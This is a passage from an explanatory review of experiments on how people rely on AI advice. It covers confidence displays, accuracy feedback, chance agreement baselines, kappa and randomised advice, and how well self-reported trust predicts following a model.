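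Confidence scores led people to follow the model more selectively, but did not make their final answers significantly more accurate. Participants were right 65% of the time on their own, and the model 75%. Zhang and colleagues point out that people and the model tended to struggle with the same cases. When the model was confident, people usually agreed with it already, so there were few mistakes left to correct. When it was unsure, their own answers were no better than the model's.

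Some arithmetic shows how little there was to gain. When a person and a model disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right. If people switch equally often whether the model is right or wrong, then:

Final accuracy = own accuracy + S × (model's accuracy − own accuracy)

With the figures above, raising the switch fraction from 40 to 60% would raise final accuracy only from 69 to 71%, a gain that would be hard to detect with 72 participants. Participants were also less accurate than the model at every level of confidence, so even rejecting its least confident answers would have lowered their accuracy on average, unless they could tell which of those answers were wrong.

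Zhang and colleagues then recruited nine more people and showed them a chart of how much each attribute had contributed to the model's prediction. They compared this group with two from the first experiment, one that saw confidence scores and one that saw neither scores nor charts. People who saw the scores switched more than people who saw neither, but people who saw the charts did not. Across the 27 people, the groups differed significantly in switching (p = 0.03) but not in agreement (p = 0.54). The researchers had recruited the chart group separately, so differences between the recruits could also have affected the result.

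In *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, Rechkemmer and Yin (2022) varied a model's stated accuracy, observed accuracy and confidence in one experiment, in which 1,224 subjects made predictions about speed dates. The model's stated accuracy was 60 or 90%, and its observed accuracy on the first twenty dates was 55 or 95%. Its confidence scores were either all between 50 and 80% or all between 80 and 100%. After each final prediction, subjects also estimated the probability that the model was right.

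Before feedback, subjects who saw high scores thought the model more likely to be right. The difference was 0.72 standard deviations for one set of predictions and 0.47 for the other. In the first case, this came to about 7 percentage points. Yet the differences in agreement and switching were no more than 0.16 standard deviations, and too uncertain to rule out zero. After feedback the contrast was even clearer, as the eta squared values that Rechkemmer and Yin give in a supplement show:

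| Effect after feedback | Belief that the model is right | Agreement | Switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed confidence | 0.071 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Stated accuracy | 0.018 | 0.006 | 0.009 |
| Observed accuracy | 0.044 | 0.029 | 0.126 |

Observed accuracy affected behaviour far more than either of the other two factors, and its effect on switching was about four times its effect on agreement. High stated accuracy raised switching mainly when the model then performed well. This supports the pattern in Yin and colleagues' second experiment, in which low observed accuracy weakened the effect of high stated accuracy.

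To explain why people believed a confident model more but did not follow it more, Rechkemmer and Yin suggest that people may switch only when their belief in the model passes some threshold, and a rise of a few points would rarely take them past it. They also suggest that people treat accuracy as a fact and confidence as the model's own estimate of how likely it is to be right. The belief question may have exaggerated the rise in belief. Subjects saw a confidence score between 0 and 1 and then gave their belief on the same scale, so some may have started from the number on the screen.

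The last suggestion does not easily explain why confidence scores affected switching in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, because those participants also learned the model's accuracy, at the end of their training. A difference in design may matter more. Zhang and colleagues showed each person scores across the whole range from 50 to 100%, so people could switch only when the model was most confident. Rechkemmer and Yin showed each person only high scores or only low ones. The two results are compatible if people use confidence to decide which of a model's answers to accept, and pay less attention to how confident the model is overall.

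*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a 2026 thesis, similarly reports that people were more confident in their own decisions when an AI system's certainty was high. The AI's certainty accounted for 12% of the variation in confidence, leaving out variation from the experiment's other factors (partial eta squared = 0.12). Average confidence rose only from about 5.6 to 5.9 on a seven-point scale, but a small rise can account for a good share of the variation if people's scores vary little.

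### Newer experiments with language models

The experiments from 2019 to 2022 made agreement and switching standard measures, mostly using models that gave only a yes or no. Researchers have since varied accuracy and confidence in experiments with language models, which can write an answer and arguments for it.

The lie-detection experiment in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* tested how people respond when they learn that an adviser is poor. Its 545 participants read transcripts from a 1950s American game show in which three contestants all claimed to be the same person, and tried to identify the honest one. They then saw guesses from a system built on the language model GPT-4. The researchers chose the transcripts so that the AI was right on one, two or three out of five, and told half the participants how many it got right. The switch rates below are shares of all transcripts (see the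 previous section).

| AI's accuracy | Participants not told | Participants told |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 (20%) | 22% | 14% |
| 2 of 5 (40%) | 24% | 17% |
| 3 of 5 (60%) | 25% | 23% |

Telling people the AI's accuracy significantly reduced switching for the two weaker advisers but not for the best one. Each row compares randomly assigned people who saw the same transcripts and guesses. Initial disagreement should therefore have been about equal within each row, so the unusual denominator does little to distort the comparison.

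Participants' expectations probably explain the pattern. Those who had not learned the AI's accuracy guessed, on average, that it was right on about 60% of transcripts. A stated accuracy of 60% therefore matched what people already expected, while 20% and 40% were lower. This fits Yin and colleagues' finding that stating an accuracy of 60% or 70% had no more effect than stating none. In both experiments, the stated accuracy seems to have mattered when it clearly differed from what people expected.

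Some participants switched to the AI's answer even after learning that it was right only 20% of the time, worse than the 33% expected from random guessing. Still, among people who did not know how bad the worst adviser was, accuracy fell from 30% before advice to 25% after it, while it barely changed among those who knew.

In a newer study, *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026), showing people a model's uncertainty did not reliably improve their accuracy. The study gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with answers from a language model, half of which were wrong. One group saw only the answers. The other three also saw how uncertain the model was about the whole answer, about each step of its reasoning, or about each word. People who saw uncertainty for each word agreed with the model more. The other two displays did not change agreement, but they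 made people less confident in their own answers. People who saw uncertainty for each step also did fewer web searches and checked fewer links.

A warning can therefore make people follow a model more, perhaps because a detailed display of doubt looks careful. But the experiment does not show that the detail itself was responsible, because the displays also differed in appearance and in how uncertainty was measured. Villavicencio and colleagues calculated word-level uncertainty from the probabilities the model gave to its words, but asked the model to rate its own uncertainty for the other two displays. They defend these differences as realistic, since developers would use different methods for each level of detail.

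When questions are hard, people can agree with a model more often when it is wrong than when it is right. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people who saw a language model's answer without sources or an explanation agreed with it 78% of the time when it was wrong and 67% when it was right. The researchers had chosen questions that fewer than half the people in a pilot study answered correctly, so the wrong answer was often the more tempting one. They attribute the result to this choice and do not expect it to hold generally. Effects like this are why Yin and colleagues kept the questions and predictions identical across the groups they compared.

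People may also be unable to tell a good adviser from a bad one unless someone tells them the right answers. Jones and colleagues varied how often a chatbot argued for the correct answer in a participant's first four conversations, then measured whether the participant followed it in a fifth. In their first experiment, the chatbot was right in all, half or none of the earlier conversations, and participants learned the correct answer after each one. Participants in the second experiment did not learn the correct answers.

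With feedback, people followed the always-right chatbot 67% of the time and the always-wrong one 21% of the time. Without feedback, they followed the always-wrong chatbot 48% of the time and the always-right one 38%, a difference that Jones and colleagues do not treat as real. The first experiment included only 123 students after exclusions, and its results for a chatbot that was right half the time were not clearly different from those for either of the other two. But the difference between the always-right and always-wrong chatbots with feedback was large, and it appeared again in a third experiment that also gave feedback.

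The lie-detection results suggest the same thing. Participants who knew nothing about the AI's accuracy switched at about the same rate whether it was right on one in five transcripts or three in five, although the transcripts also differed between the two cases. The term "observed accuracy" is slightly misleading, because Yin and colleagues' subjects read the model's accuracy on a feedback screen rather than working it out from its predictions. People who ask a chatbot about an unfamiliar subject usually don't get that feedback.

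In the speed-dating experiment, people followed the model more after learning that it was 80% accurate. In the chatbot experiments by Jones and colleagues, people followed the advice readily from the beginning, and a good record added little. The main change was that people relied on the chatbot less after learning that it had been wrong. People may expect more from AI than they did in 2019, but the form of the advice probably matters too. In their third experiment, a conversation persuaded people much more than a one-line hint that named the answer. But a good record did not help the conversational chatbot significantly more than it helped the hint. This suggests that people were learning how often the source was right, much as they might with a warning light, even when the source could argue for its answer.

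## Can people agree with a model without being influenced by it?

A person and a model that are both usually right will often give the same answer, even if the person never sees the model's. Suppose a person answers 65% of yes-or-no questions correctly, a model answers 80% correctly, and their mistakes are independent. Both are right on 0.65 × 0.80 = 52% of the questions. Both are wrong on 0.35 × 0.20 = 7%, and they agree on these too because a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer. They therefore agree on 59% of the questions before the person sees any advice, the same as Ana's initial rate of agreement in the earlier example.

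If the person's accuracy is a and the model's is b, then:

Agreement by coincidence = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

### How the baseline moves

The baseline rises quickly with skill:

| Person's accuracy | Model 60% accurate | Model 80% accurate | Model 95% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 65% | 53% | 59% | 64% |
| 80% | 56% | 68% | 77% |
| 95% | 59% | 77% | 90.5% |

*More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), which compares vision models with people, uses the figure in the bottom right corner to explain why raw overlap is a poor measure of similarity. The same problem affects research on trust. An expert who was right 95% of the time and ignored an equally accurate model would still agree with it on 90.5% of tasks, while Ana, who often switched to the model's answer, agreed with it on only 85%.

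Extra answer options lower the baseline, because two people can be wrong in different ways. With four options and equally tempting wrong answers, two people would choose the same answer on only a third of the 7% of questions that both get wrong, and total agreement would fall from 59% to 54%. For someone who is guessing, the drop is much larger, from 50% to 25%. In practice, some wrong answers are more tempting than others. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) therefore measures how often two deciders choose the same wrong answer among the cases that both get wrong.

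Shared errors can affect agreement more than skill or the number of options does. If q is the share of yes-or-no questions that the person and the model both get wrong, they agree on a + b − 1 + 2q of the questions. For the 65% person and the 80% model, agreement is 45% if they are never wrong on the same question and 85% if the person is wrong on every question the model gets wrong. So a person who ignored the model could still match Ana's 85% agreement.

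Some overlap is normal, as in Zhang and colleagues' income-prediction task, because the same questions tend to be hard for everyone. The amount differs between models. *More Accurate, Less Human* reports a correlation of 0.81 between the items Claude Opus 4.6 got right and the items people found easy, compared with 0.53 for the vision model SigLIP.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, show how much agreement without advice varies between tasks. They analysed ten datasets in which people made binary judgments about things such as skin lesions, deepfakes and online reviews. People working without advice agreed with the AI on 78% of book reviews but on only 51% of hotel reviews that might have been fake. If an experiment with advice found 80% agreement on both, the advice would have raised agreement by 2 percentage points for the book reviews and 29 for the hotel reviews.

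### Comparing with people who see no advice

The simplest remedy is to measure how people answer without the model's advice. Suresh, Lao and Liccardi did this in *Misplaced Trust* (2020), an early study of 175 adults. Each participant answered 32 picture questions. Half involved telling similar animals apart, such as leopards and jaguars, and half involved judging which of two crowds was larger. Participants saw no advice on a quarter of the questions and a real model's recommendation on the rest, sometimes with short videos about the model, its training data and its performance.

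The researchers knew what the model would have recommended on the questions without advice, so they could count how often people matched a recommendation they had never seen:

| | Animals | Crowds |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without advice | 58.7% | 71.9% |
| Matched the hidden recommendation | 50.7% | 50.4% |
| Matched the recommendation when they saw it | 84.4% | 77.5% |
| Difference | 33.7 points | 27.1 points |

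People were much better at comparing crowds than at identifying animals, but their baselines were almost identical because Suresh and colleagues chose questions on which the model was right exactly half the time. When b is 0.5, the formula gives 50% whatever the person's skill, as long as people find the questions the model got right as hard as the ones it got wrong, as they did here.

The difference is good evidence that the recommendations changed people's answers. It was also large when the model was wrong. On crowd questions where the recommendation was wrong, people were right 71% of the time without it and 35% of the time after seeing it. Suresh and colleagues sorted participants into five groups by their knowledge of mathematics and machine learning, and agreement rose in all five, including the 19 people who scored highest on both. Suresh and colleagues call this trust, but participants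 earned nothing extra for correct answers, so they had little to lose by following the model.

Subtracting the baseline doesn't make different tasks fully comparable, because a high baseline leaves less room for agreement to rise. On the animal questions, agreement could have risen by at most 49.3 points, and it rose by 33.7, or 68% of the available room. On the crowd questions, it rose by 55% of the available room. If nobody moved away from the advice, these percentages estimate the switch fraction in an experiment that didn't record initial answers.

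A comparison with a control group can't show which answers the advice changed. It can also miss influence altogether, since some people may move towards the model's answers while others deliberately move away, so that average agreement stays the same. The control group also has to answer the same questions without help, which is difficult to arrange in a workplace where everyone already uses the model.

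### Correcting for chance

An older remedy from statistics needs no control group. In 1960 Jacob Cohen was looking for a way to measure agreement between two observers who sort the same material into categories. As *A Re-analysis of Repeatability and Reproducibility in the Ames-USDOE-FBI Study* (2022) recounts, Cohen thought the raw percentage plainly inadequate because "a certain amount of agreement is to be expected by chance". Cohen's measure, kappa, is the excess over chance as a share of the largest possible excess:

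Kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Kappa is 0 when two observers agree exactly as often as chance predicts, and 1 when they always agree.

*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) models one party as copying the other's answer some of the time and otherwise answering independently. If both parties are equally accurate, kappa is the share of answers copied. If they aren't, kappa has to be adjusted to give that share.

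Ana's case shows why the adjustment matters. Suppose she was right on 65% of questions at first, the model was right on 80%, and she switched equally often to right and wrong advice. Her final answers would be right 74.5% of the time. Two independent deciders with accuracies of 74.5% and 80% would agree on 64.7% of questions, so her kappa is (0.85 − 0.647) / (1 − 0.647), or about 0.58. She switched to the model's answer on 63% of the questions where they first disagreed. Klein and colleagues' formula gives this 63%, but a reader who took kappa as her switching rate would underestimate the model's influence on her.

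Shared errors are a worse problem, because no adjustment for accuracy removes them. One example is the person who ignored the model but was wrong on every question that it got wrong. That person agreed with the model 85% of the time when chance predicted 59%, which gives a kappa of 0.63. This is higher than Ana's kappa, even though the model had no influence on that person. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) uses kappa to test whether vision models and people fail on the same images. Nobody gives or receives advice in that setting, and a high kappa is a sign of similar mistakes.

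Kappa is also noisy. Klein and colleagues find that its 95% range can still be about 0.2 wide after 400 trials, and most participants in an advice experiment complete far fewer. Kappa is zero if either party is always right while the other sometimes errs, no matter how often they agree.

### Counting only disagreements

The switch fraction removes this kind of coincidence without assuming independence, but it requires an initial answer from each person. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025), a field study of students using ChatGPT, points out that people who are still learning a subject may not have one.

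Even people who switch to the model's answer might have done so without the advice, because they had second thoughts. Those second thoughts would often be justified, since disagreeing with a good model is a sign that the first answer was wrong. In the opening example, the person who is right 65% of the time is wrong in 28 of every 41 disagreements with the model that is right 80% of the time.

Berger and colleagues' data give an idea of how much this could matter. They compared people who could revise their answer after seeing that the AI disagreed with a second person who answered the same question without seeing the AI's answer:

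| After a person and the AI disagree | Advised person adopts the AI's answer | Second, unadvised person gives the AI's answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI is right | 34% | 71% |
| AI is wrong | 20% | 53% |

The people who saw no advice matched the AI more than twice as often as the people who saw it. The first group had no earlier answer to defend, so the table doesn't show how often the advised people would have changed their minds unprompted. But it does show that people who came to the question fresh often gave the AI's answer on their own. Researchers could separate second thoughts from influence by asking a control group to reconsider their answers without advice.

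### Randomising the advice

Most of these difficulties arise because a model's advice depends on the question. A good model outputs "yes" mainly when the correct answer is yes, and people who look at the same evidence tend to answer "yes" too. Researchers can remove this correlation by randomly choosing which answer to show each person as the model's recommendation.

Suppose 200 people predict whether a speed dater wants a second meeting. A coin toss decides whether each person sees the recommendation "yes" or "no", and 100 people see each. They then do the same for a second dater:

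| | Answer "yes" after seeing "yes" | Answer "yes" after seeing "no" | Effect of the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First dater | 70 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 30 points |
| Second dater | 95 of 100 | 90 of 100 | 5 points |

Apart from chance, the two groups differ only in the recommendation they saw, so the recommendation must have caused any difference too large to be chance. The 95% range for the difference is about 17 to 43 points for the first dater, but the 5-point difference for the second dater could easily be chance.

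If a real model had recommended "yes" to everyone about both daters, the experimenter would have recorded 70% agreement for the first dater and 95% for the second, and might have concluded that people trusted the model more on the second. The randomised comparison shows that the model's recommendation influenced people more on the first. Most people thought the answer for the second dater was obvious and gave that answer regardless of what the model recommended.

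Randomisation also fixes baseline agreement at 50% on yes-or-no questions, regardless of how skilled people are or how many errors they share with real models. For the first dater, 70 people matched "yes" and 60 matched "no", so overall agreement was 65%, or 50% plus half the effect.

The 30-point difference is an average. If nobody reacts against the model, 30% of people would give whichever answer it recommended, 40% would say "yes" regardless, and 30% would say "no" regardless. If some people do react against it, more than 30% must be following it to produce the same difference. The experiment can't identify which people the advice swayed, because each person sees only one of the two recommendations.

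The main drawback of a coin toss is that it gives wrong advice half the time. That may be harmless in a game about speed dating, but it would be unacceptable with real patients, and participants who received feedback would soon learn that the model was useless. Researchers can reduce this problem by using two real models of similar quality and randomising which one each person sees on cases where the two disagree. In *Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms* (2022), Fogliato, Fazelpour and colleagues built such a pair to predict whether criminal defendants would be rearrested. Both models were right 66% of the time, but they disagreed about some defendants. This let the researchers control how often the advice matched each participant's own predictions without inventing any advice.

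### When agreement creates trust

Coincidental agreement inflates a measure of trust, but it can also produce trust. People who never learn the right answers have few ways to judge an adviser, and one is to check whether the adviser agrees with them.

Judging an adviser's accuracy by how often it agrees with you is sensible if you and the adviser make independent errors and are both right more often than not. Someone who is right 70% of the time will agree with an 80%-accurate adviser on 62% of yes-or-no questions and with a 60%-accurate adviser on 54%, so a 20-point gap in accuracy produces only an 8-point gap in agreement. The rule fails when errors overlap, because an adviser who repeats a person's mistakes will look reliable to them.

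Pescetelli and Yeung (2019), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, tested this with advisers presented as people through photographs and recorded voices. In their second experiment, 46 participants saw two boxes of dots for about a sixth of a second and judged which held more. The software adjusted the difficulty so that everyone was right about 70% of the time. Participants marked their answer and their confidence on a single scale, heard an adviser say "left" or "right", and could then move their mark. Half heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong, and the other half got no feedback on individual answers.

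The four advisers were right on either 80 or 60% of trials and agreed with the participant on either 80 or 60%, in every combination. Pescetelli and Yeung separated accuracy from agreement by controlling what each adviser did when the participant was wrong. In every ten trials, a participant would typically be right on seven and wrong on three. The averages for the two most revealing advisers were:

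| | Agrees when participant is right | Agrees when participant is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate, often disagrees | 5.5 of 7 | 0.5 of 3 |
| Inaccurate, often agrees | 5.5 of 7 | 2.5 of 3 |

The two agreed with the participant's correct answers equally often, but the inaccurate one also agreed with most of the participant's mistakes. Its agreement was a slight sign of error, so an ideal participant would have become less confident after hearing it.

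Without feedback, participants gave higher trust ratings to the advisers who agreed with them, and accuracy had no detectable effect on the ratings. Agreement also increased influence, which Pescetelli and Yeung measured by how far participants moved their mark towards the advice. Accuracy had a smaller, borderline effect on influence (p = 0.05, compared with 0.007 for agreement). Participants may have sensed that some advisers contradicted them mainly when they were unsure. With feedback, accuracy affected both trust ratings and influence more than agreement did, but agreement still raised both.

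The third experiment, with 48 people in the analysis, kept the advisers' accuracy and overall agreement equal but varied when they agreed with participants. Without feedback, participants rated an adviser who agreed with their confident answers as more trustworthy than one whose agreement didn't depend on their confidence, and they were also more influenced by that adviser. They seem to have used their own confidence in place of feedback. With feedback, the adviser who agreed with confident answers was the least trusted of the three. Each feedback group had only about 25 people, so the direction of these effects is more certain than their size.

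Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, looked for the same effect with a machine learning model. They asked 315 people to predict the outcomes of speed dates, then picked twenty dates on which people were confident and at least 80% gave the same answer, which was sometimes wrong. Another 301 people then predicted these twenty dates with advice from a model that gave the popular answer on 40%, 70% or 100% of them. All three versions of the model were right on 70% of the dates, and subjects received no feedback. Everyone then predicted ten harder dates, on which all three versions gave the same advice.

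On those ten dates, subjects followed the model more if it had agreed with them most than if it had agreed with them least. The difference was 0.34 standard deviations for the agreement fraction and 0.49 for the switch fraction. They followed it more whether it was right or wrong. The subjects it had agreed with most also rated it as more accurate, competent and trustworthy, although it had been no more accurate for them.

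In a second experiment with 466 people, Lu and Yin told subjects before the last ten dates that the model had been right on either 50% or 80% of the first twenty. Earlier agreement with the model then had no detectable overall effect on how often subjects followed it, but the accuracy figure had a clear effect. People seem to use agreement to judge a model's accuracy, and largely stop doing so when they are told how accurate it has been.

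Lu and Yin's third experiment varied how confident people were when they agreed or disagreed with the model. Confident disagreements made subjects follow the model less if they had mostly agreed with it on cases they felt sure about, but the confidence of their disagreements made no significant difference if they had mostly agreed on cases they felt unsure about. This result is weaker evidence because the groups also differed in how often they agreed with the model. Lu and Yin therefore analysed only the 308 of 402 subjects who had agreed on eight tasks or fewer. Selecting people by what they did during an experiment can undo some of the benefit of random assignment.

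In a study by Fogliato and colleagues, 493 participants predicted rearrests with an algorithm that agreed with them on one, five or nine of ten hard cases. More agreement barely changed how often they followed the algorithm afterwards, a much smaller effect than Lu and Yin found. Without feedback, participants switched to its answer somewhat more often after five matches than after one, but not clearly more often after nine than after five. The choice of cases may explain the difference between the studies. Participants were right on only 45% of the hard cases and felt less sure of them, so they could learn little about the algorithm from a match. They also saw its probability estimates and read that these were well calibrated, which gave them another reason to rely on it.

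People may respond to agreement even when it carries no information. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) broke an AI system's advice down by the kind of data behind each part. People relied on the advice more when the parts agreed, although agreement was unrelated to whether the advice was correct. The parts of such a system may share one underlying model, which would make their agreement weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources.

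It is therefore risky to validate agreement as a measure of trust by showing that it correlates with trust ratings. Ben, who never switched, might well rate the model highly because its answers kept matching what he already thought. Ana, whose initial answers differed from the model's much more often, might rate it lower. Across many people like them, agreement and ratings would rise together, even though the model had influenced people like Ben the least.

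The switch fraction can also depend on how often a model has already agreed with people. In Lu and Yin's first experiment, people switched at different rates with equally accurate models because of how often the models had agreed with them earlier. If an experimenter compares two models and finds more switching with one, the reason may be that it agreed with people's initial answers more often. The experimenter can check this by comparing initial agreement in the two groups.

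A model's agreement can also influence people without changing their answers. Among participants who received no feedback in Fogliato and colleagues' experiment, those whose algorithm agreed with them on five hard cases rated their confidence in their own predictive ability 0.38 points higher, on a five-point scale, than those whose algorithm agreed on one. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier work in which agreeing with an AI's conclusion made people examine its reasoning less. A doctor who makes a diagnosis, sees that the model agrees and cancels a further test has been influenced by the model. The switch fraction would leave this case out, and the agreement fraction would count it the same as a coincidence.

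## Do people who say they trust a model follow it more?

People who say they trust a model usually follow it more than people who say they don't, but the size of the difference varies widely between studies. Researchers normally report the relationship as a correlation between −1 and 1. At 0, trust ratings don't help predict how often people follow the model, while at 1 the two rise together in a straight line. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in how often people follow the model that a straight-line prediction from their trust ratings accounts for, which is 25% for a correlation of 0.5.

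Suppose someone's trust rating is above the median, and we guess that they also follow the model more than the median person does. With a correlation of 0, we would be right half the time. If both measures are roughly bell-shaped, we would be right 55% of the time with a correlation of 0.15, 61% with 0.35 and 70% with 0.58. Published correlations cover about this range.

### Older research on automation

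Patton searched research on how people work with machines for studies that recorded both a trust questionnaire and what Patton calls dependence, meaning either switching the automation on or agreeing with its output. The first chapter of Patton's dissertation lists 25 correlations between trust ratings and dependence, taken from ten papers, with an average of 0.15. Trust ratings therefore accounted for only about 2% of the variation in dependence. Patton describes the average as weighted, but 0.15 is the plain average of the listed correlations. Weighting them by number of participants gives an only slightly higher average, about 0.165.

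The individual correlations range from −0.23 to 0.71. Some of that spread must be chance, because several samples were tiny. The 0.71 comes from six people and has a 95% confidence interval of about −0.24 to 0.97. The average may also be slightly too high. Patton notes that one paper gave the value of a significant correlation but not of a non-significant one, so the average could include only the first.

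*The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024), a later published version of this review, again found a low average correlation between trust and dependence across people. In experiments that varied the automation's reliability, trust ratings rose with reliability about twice as fast as dependence did.

The exact ratio depends on how one compares points on a rating scale with percentages of decisions. In the factory experiment by Yu and colleagues, ratings also fell much further than agreement as the warning system got worse, and people can still be better off following a system that they rate much lower than before.

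### Newer research on AI advice

Studies of AI advice have mostly found stronger correlations. The largest, *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025), asked 410 American adults which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. For each of forty questions, participants gave an answer, saw advice they believed came from ChatGPT, and then answered again. The advice actually came from earlier participants' answers, which let the researchers control its accuracy. It conflicted with the initial answer on 39% of the questions, and participants switched on 58% of those. At the end, they rated how much they trusted ChatGPT, both for advice on this task and in general.

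Kopka, Majeed and colleagues (2026), in *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)*, tested a new questionnaire about trust in a single piece of health advice. Each of 385 people in the UK read a description of a patient's symptoms and chose between emergency care, a doctor's appointment and self-care. They then saw a language model's advice, chose again, and filled in the new questionnaire and two older ones, the checklist by Jian and colleagues and a measure of people's general tendency to trust technology. The correlations between questionnaire scores and behaviour come from the 146 people whose first choice differed from the advice.

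*Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025) studied 223 dermatologists. For each of 24 pictures of skin lesions, they set a slider between "definitely benign" and "definitely malignant", saw where an AI system placed the lesion, and could then move the slider. Afterwards they rated five statements about the system, such as "I believe in the system".

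Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, showed 208 people eight factual claims, each with an AI system's verdict, how certain the system was, and two documents they could open. For each claim, participants either used the AI's verdict or chose to do more research. They completed a trust questionnaire at the end. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reprints this experiment, so its finding about certainty and confidence, described earlier, comes from the same 208 people.

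| Study | What people rated | Behaviour | Correlation | Variation accounted for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colombatto and colleagues | Trust in ChatGPT on this task | Switching on disagreements | 0.58 | 34% |
| | Trust in ChatGPT in general | Same | 0.41 | 17% |
| Warren and colleagues | Trust in this AI system | Using the AI's verdict | 0.43 | 18% |
| Kopka and colleagues | Trust in this piece of advice | One decision to switch or stay | 0.35 | 12% |
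| | Jian and colleagues' checklist | Same | 0.24 | 6% |
| | General tendency to trust technology | Same | 0.07 | 0.5% |
| Küper and colleagues | Trust in this AI system | Weight of advice | 0.24 | 6% |

### Two published results that need correcting

Küper and colleagues also found that dermatologists who trusted the AI more were more likely to correct a wrong initial answer when the AI's advice was right (a higher relative AI reliance, or RAIR). They were also less likely to keep a right initial answer when the advice was wrong (a lower relative self-reliance, or RSR). Trust was therefore associated with following the AI more in general, not with being better at telling its good advice from its bad.

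The paper reports that trust explains 24.1% of the variation in RAIR and 21% in RSR, but these shares do not match the test statistics printed beside them. In a regression with one predictor, the share of variation explained is F / (F + degrees of freedom), where F is the test statistic. This gives 13.9 / (13.9 + 222), or 5.9%, for RAIR and 10.2 / (10.2 + 222), or 4.4%, for RSR. The square roots of these shares are 0.24 and 0.21, so the published percentages are almost certainly unsquared correlations.

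In the fact-checking experiment by Warren and colleagues, trust correlated positively with use of the AI's verdict across all 208 people (0.425). But the paper reports a negative correlation within each of the experiment's three groups, which saw different kinds of explanation (−0.35, −0.17 and −0.35).

If one group trusts the system much more than another and also follows it much more, the overall correlation can be positive even when the correlation within each group is negative. But to turn an average of −0.29 within groups into 0.425 overall, differences between the groups would have to account for more than half of the variation in both measures. In the experiment, they accounted for less than 2% of the variation in following the AI, and the groups did not differ significantly in trust.

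A mislabelled result is a much more likely explanation. Warren and colleagues also asked people which sources of information they had based each decision on. People who trusted the system more reported using the documents less, with a correlation of −0.29, which is exactly the average of the three puzzling group correlations. Those three figures probably describe the link between trust and use of the documents, and the overall correlation of 0.425 is the more reliable figure for the link between trust and following the system.

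One participant's comment suggests a reason for the negative correlation: "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". Patton found a similar pattern in three correlations between trust and how much people looked at the automation. These averaged −0.31, but came from only two studies, with 35 and six people. A distrustful person who checks the evidence and finds that the model was right will give the same final answer as a trusting person who never checked. Measuring how much they checked would show the difference in trust, but measuring agreement would not.

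### What people rate, and when

In both studies that compared broad and specific questions about trust, the more specific question predicted behaviour better. Colombatto and colleagues found that behaviour correlated more strongly with trust on the task than with trust in general. Kopka and colleagues found the highest correlation for trust in one piece of advice and almost none for a general tendency to trust technology. This makes sense because someone may trust ChatGPT to write a letter but not to compare the populations of Colombia and Germany.

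Kopka and colleagues present the result as an advantage of their new scale. The gap between 0.35 and 0.07 is unlikely to be due to chance. The evidence for the gap between 0.35 and 0.24 is weaker. A rough calculation, which allows for the same 146 people filling in both questionnaires, gives a p-value of about 0.09.

The new scale's wording may also help it predict behaviour. Two of its five trust items are about feeling "comfortable about following" the advice and "positive about relying on" it, and people answered them just after deciding whether to follow that advice. Someone who had just switched would find it odd to say they were uncomfortable following it. Questions this close to the behaviour should predict it well, but the correlation is then weaker evidence of a separate attitude that guides behaviour.

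The same doubt applies to every study in the table, because all of them collected trust ratings after people had made their decisions. A participant who has accepted ChatGPT's answer a dozen times might conclude from this that they trust it. If people judge their trust partly by what they have just done, the correlation will be higher than it would have been with ratings collected in advance, but none of these studies measured by how much.

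The correlation also depends on which behaviour a study measures. Many of Patton's correlations use agreement with the automation, and coincidental agreement tends to weaken them. Colombatto and colleagues counted only answers that people changed after a disagreement. This may be one reason their correlation is so much higher, but the studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

Stated trust can also correlate with following a model only if people differ in how often they follow it. The dermatologists in the study by Küper and colleagues rarely changed their answers. When their first answer was wrong and the AI was right, they corrected it only 10% of the time. If nearly everyone ignores the advice, there is little variation in behaviour for even a perfect measure of trust to predict.

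### Noisy scores

Part of the reason for low correlations is that both measures contain chance. Someone with only a few disagreements may have a high switch fraction by luck, and luck does not correlate with anything. Statisticians call the share of variation between people that reflects real differences the reliability of a score (a separate idea from the reliability of a machine). In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman showed how low reliability shrinks a correlation, an effect known as attenuation:

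Observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the ratings × reliability of the behaviour)

Suppose the true correlation between trust and switching is 0.6, and the reliability is 0.8 for the trust questionnaire and 0.5 for the switch fraction. Measurement error would lower the observed correlation to 0.6 × √(0.8 × 0.5), or about 0.38. Trust would then appear to account for 14% of the variation in switching, instead of the true 36%.

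The reliability of a switch fraction depends heavily on the number of disagreements. Suppose people's real tendencies to switch average 50%, with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. The variance of these real differences is 0.25², or 0.0625. A single decision to switch or stay has a total variance of 0.25, which leaves 0.1875 for chance, three times as much as the real differences. Averaging over D disagreements divides the chance part by D, so the reliability is D / (D + 3). With a true correlation of 0.6 and a questionnaire of reliability 0.8, this gives:

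| Disagreements per person | Reliability of switch fraction | Observed correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 8 | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| 15 | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| 41 | 0.93 | 0.52 |

Participants disagreed with the model about fifteen times each in the countries task and once each in the health-advice study. The correlations could therefore differ considerably between the two studies even if trust and switching were equally closely related in both.

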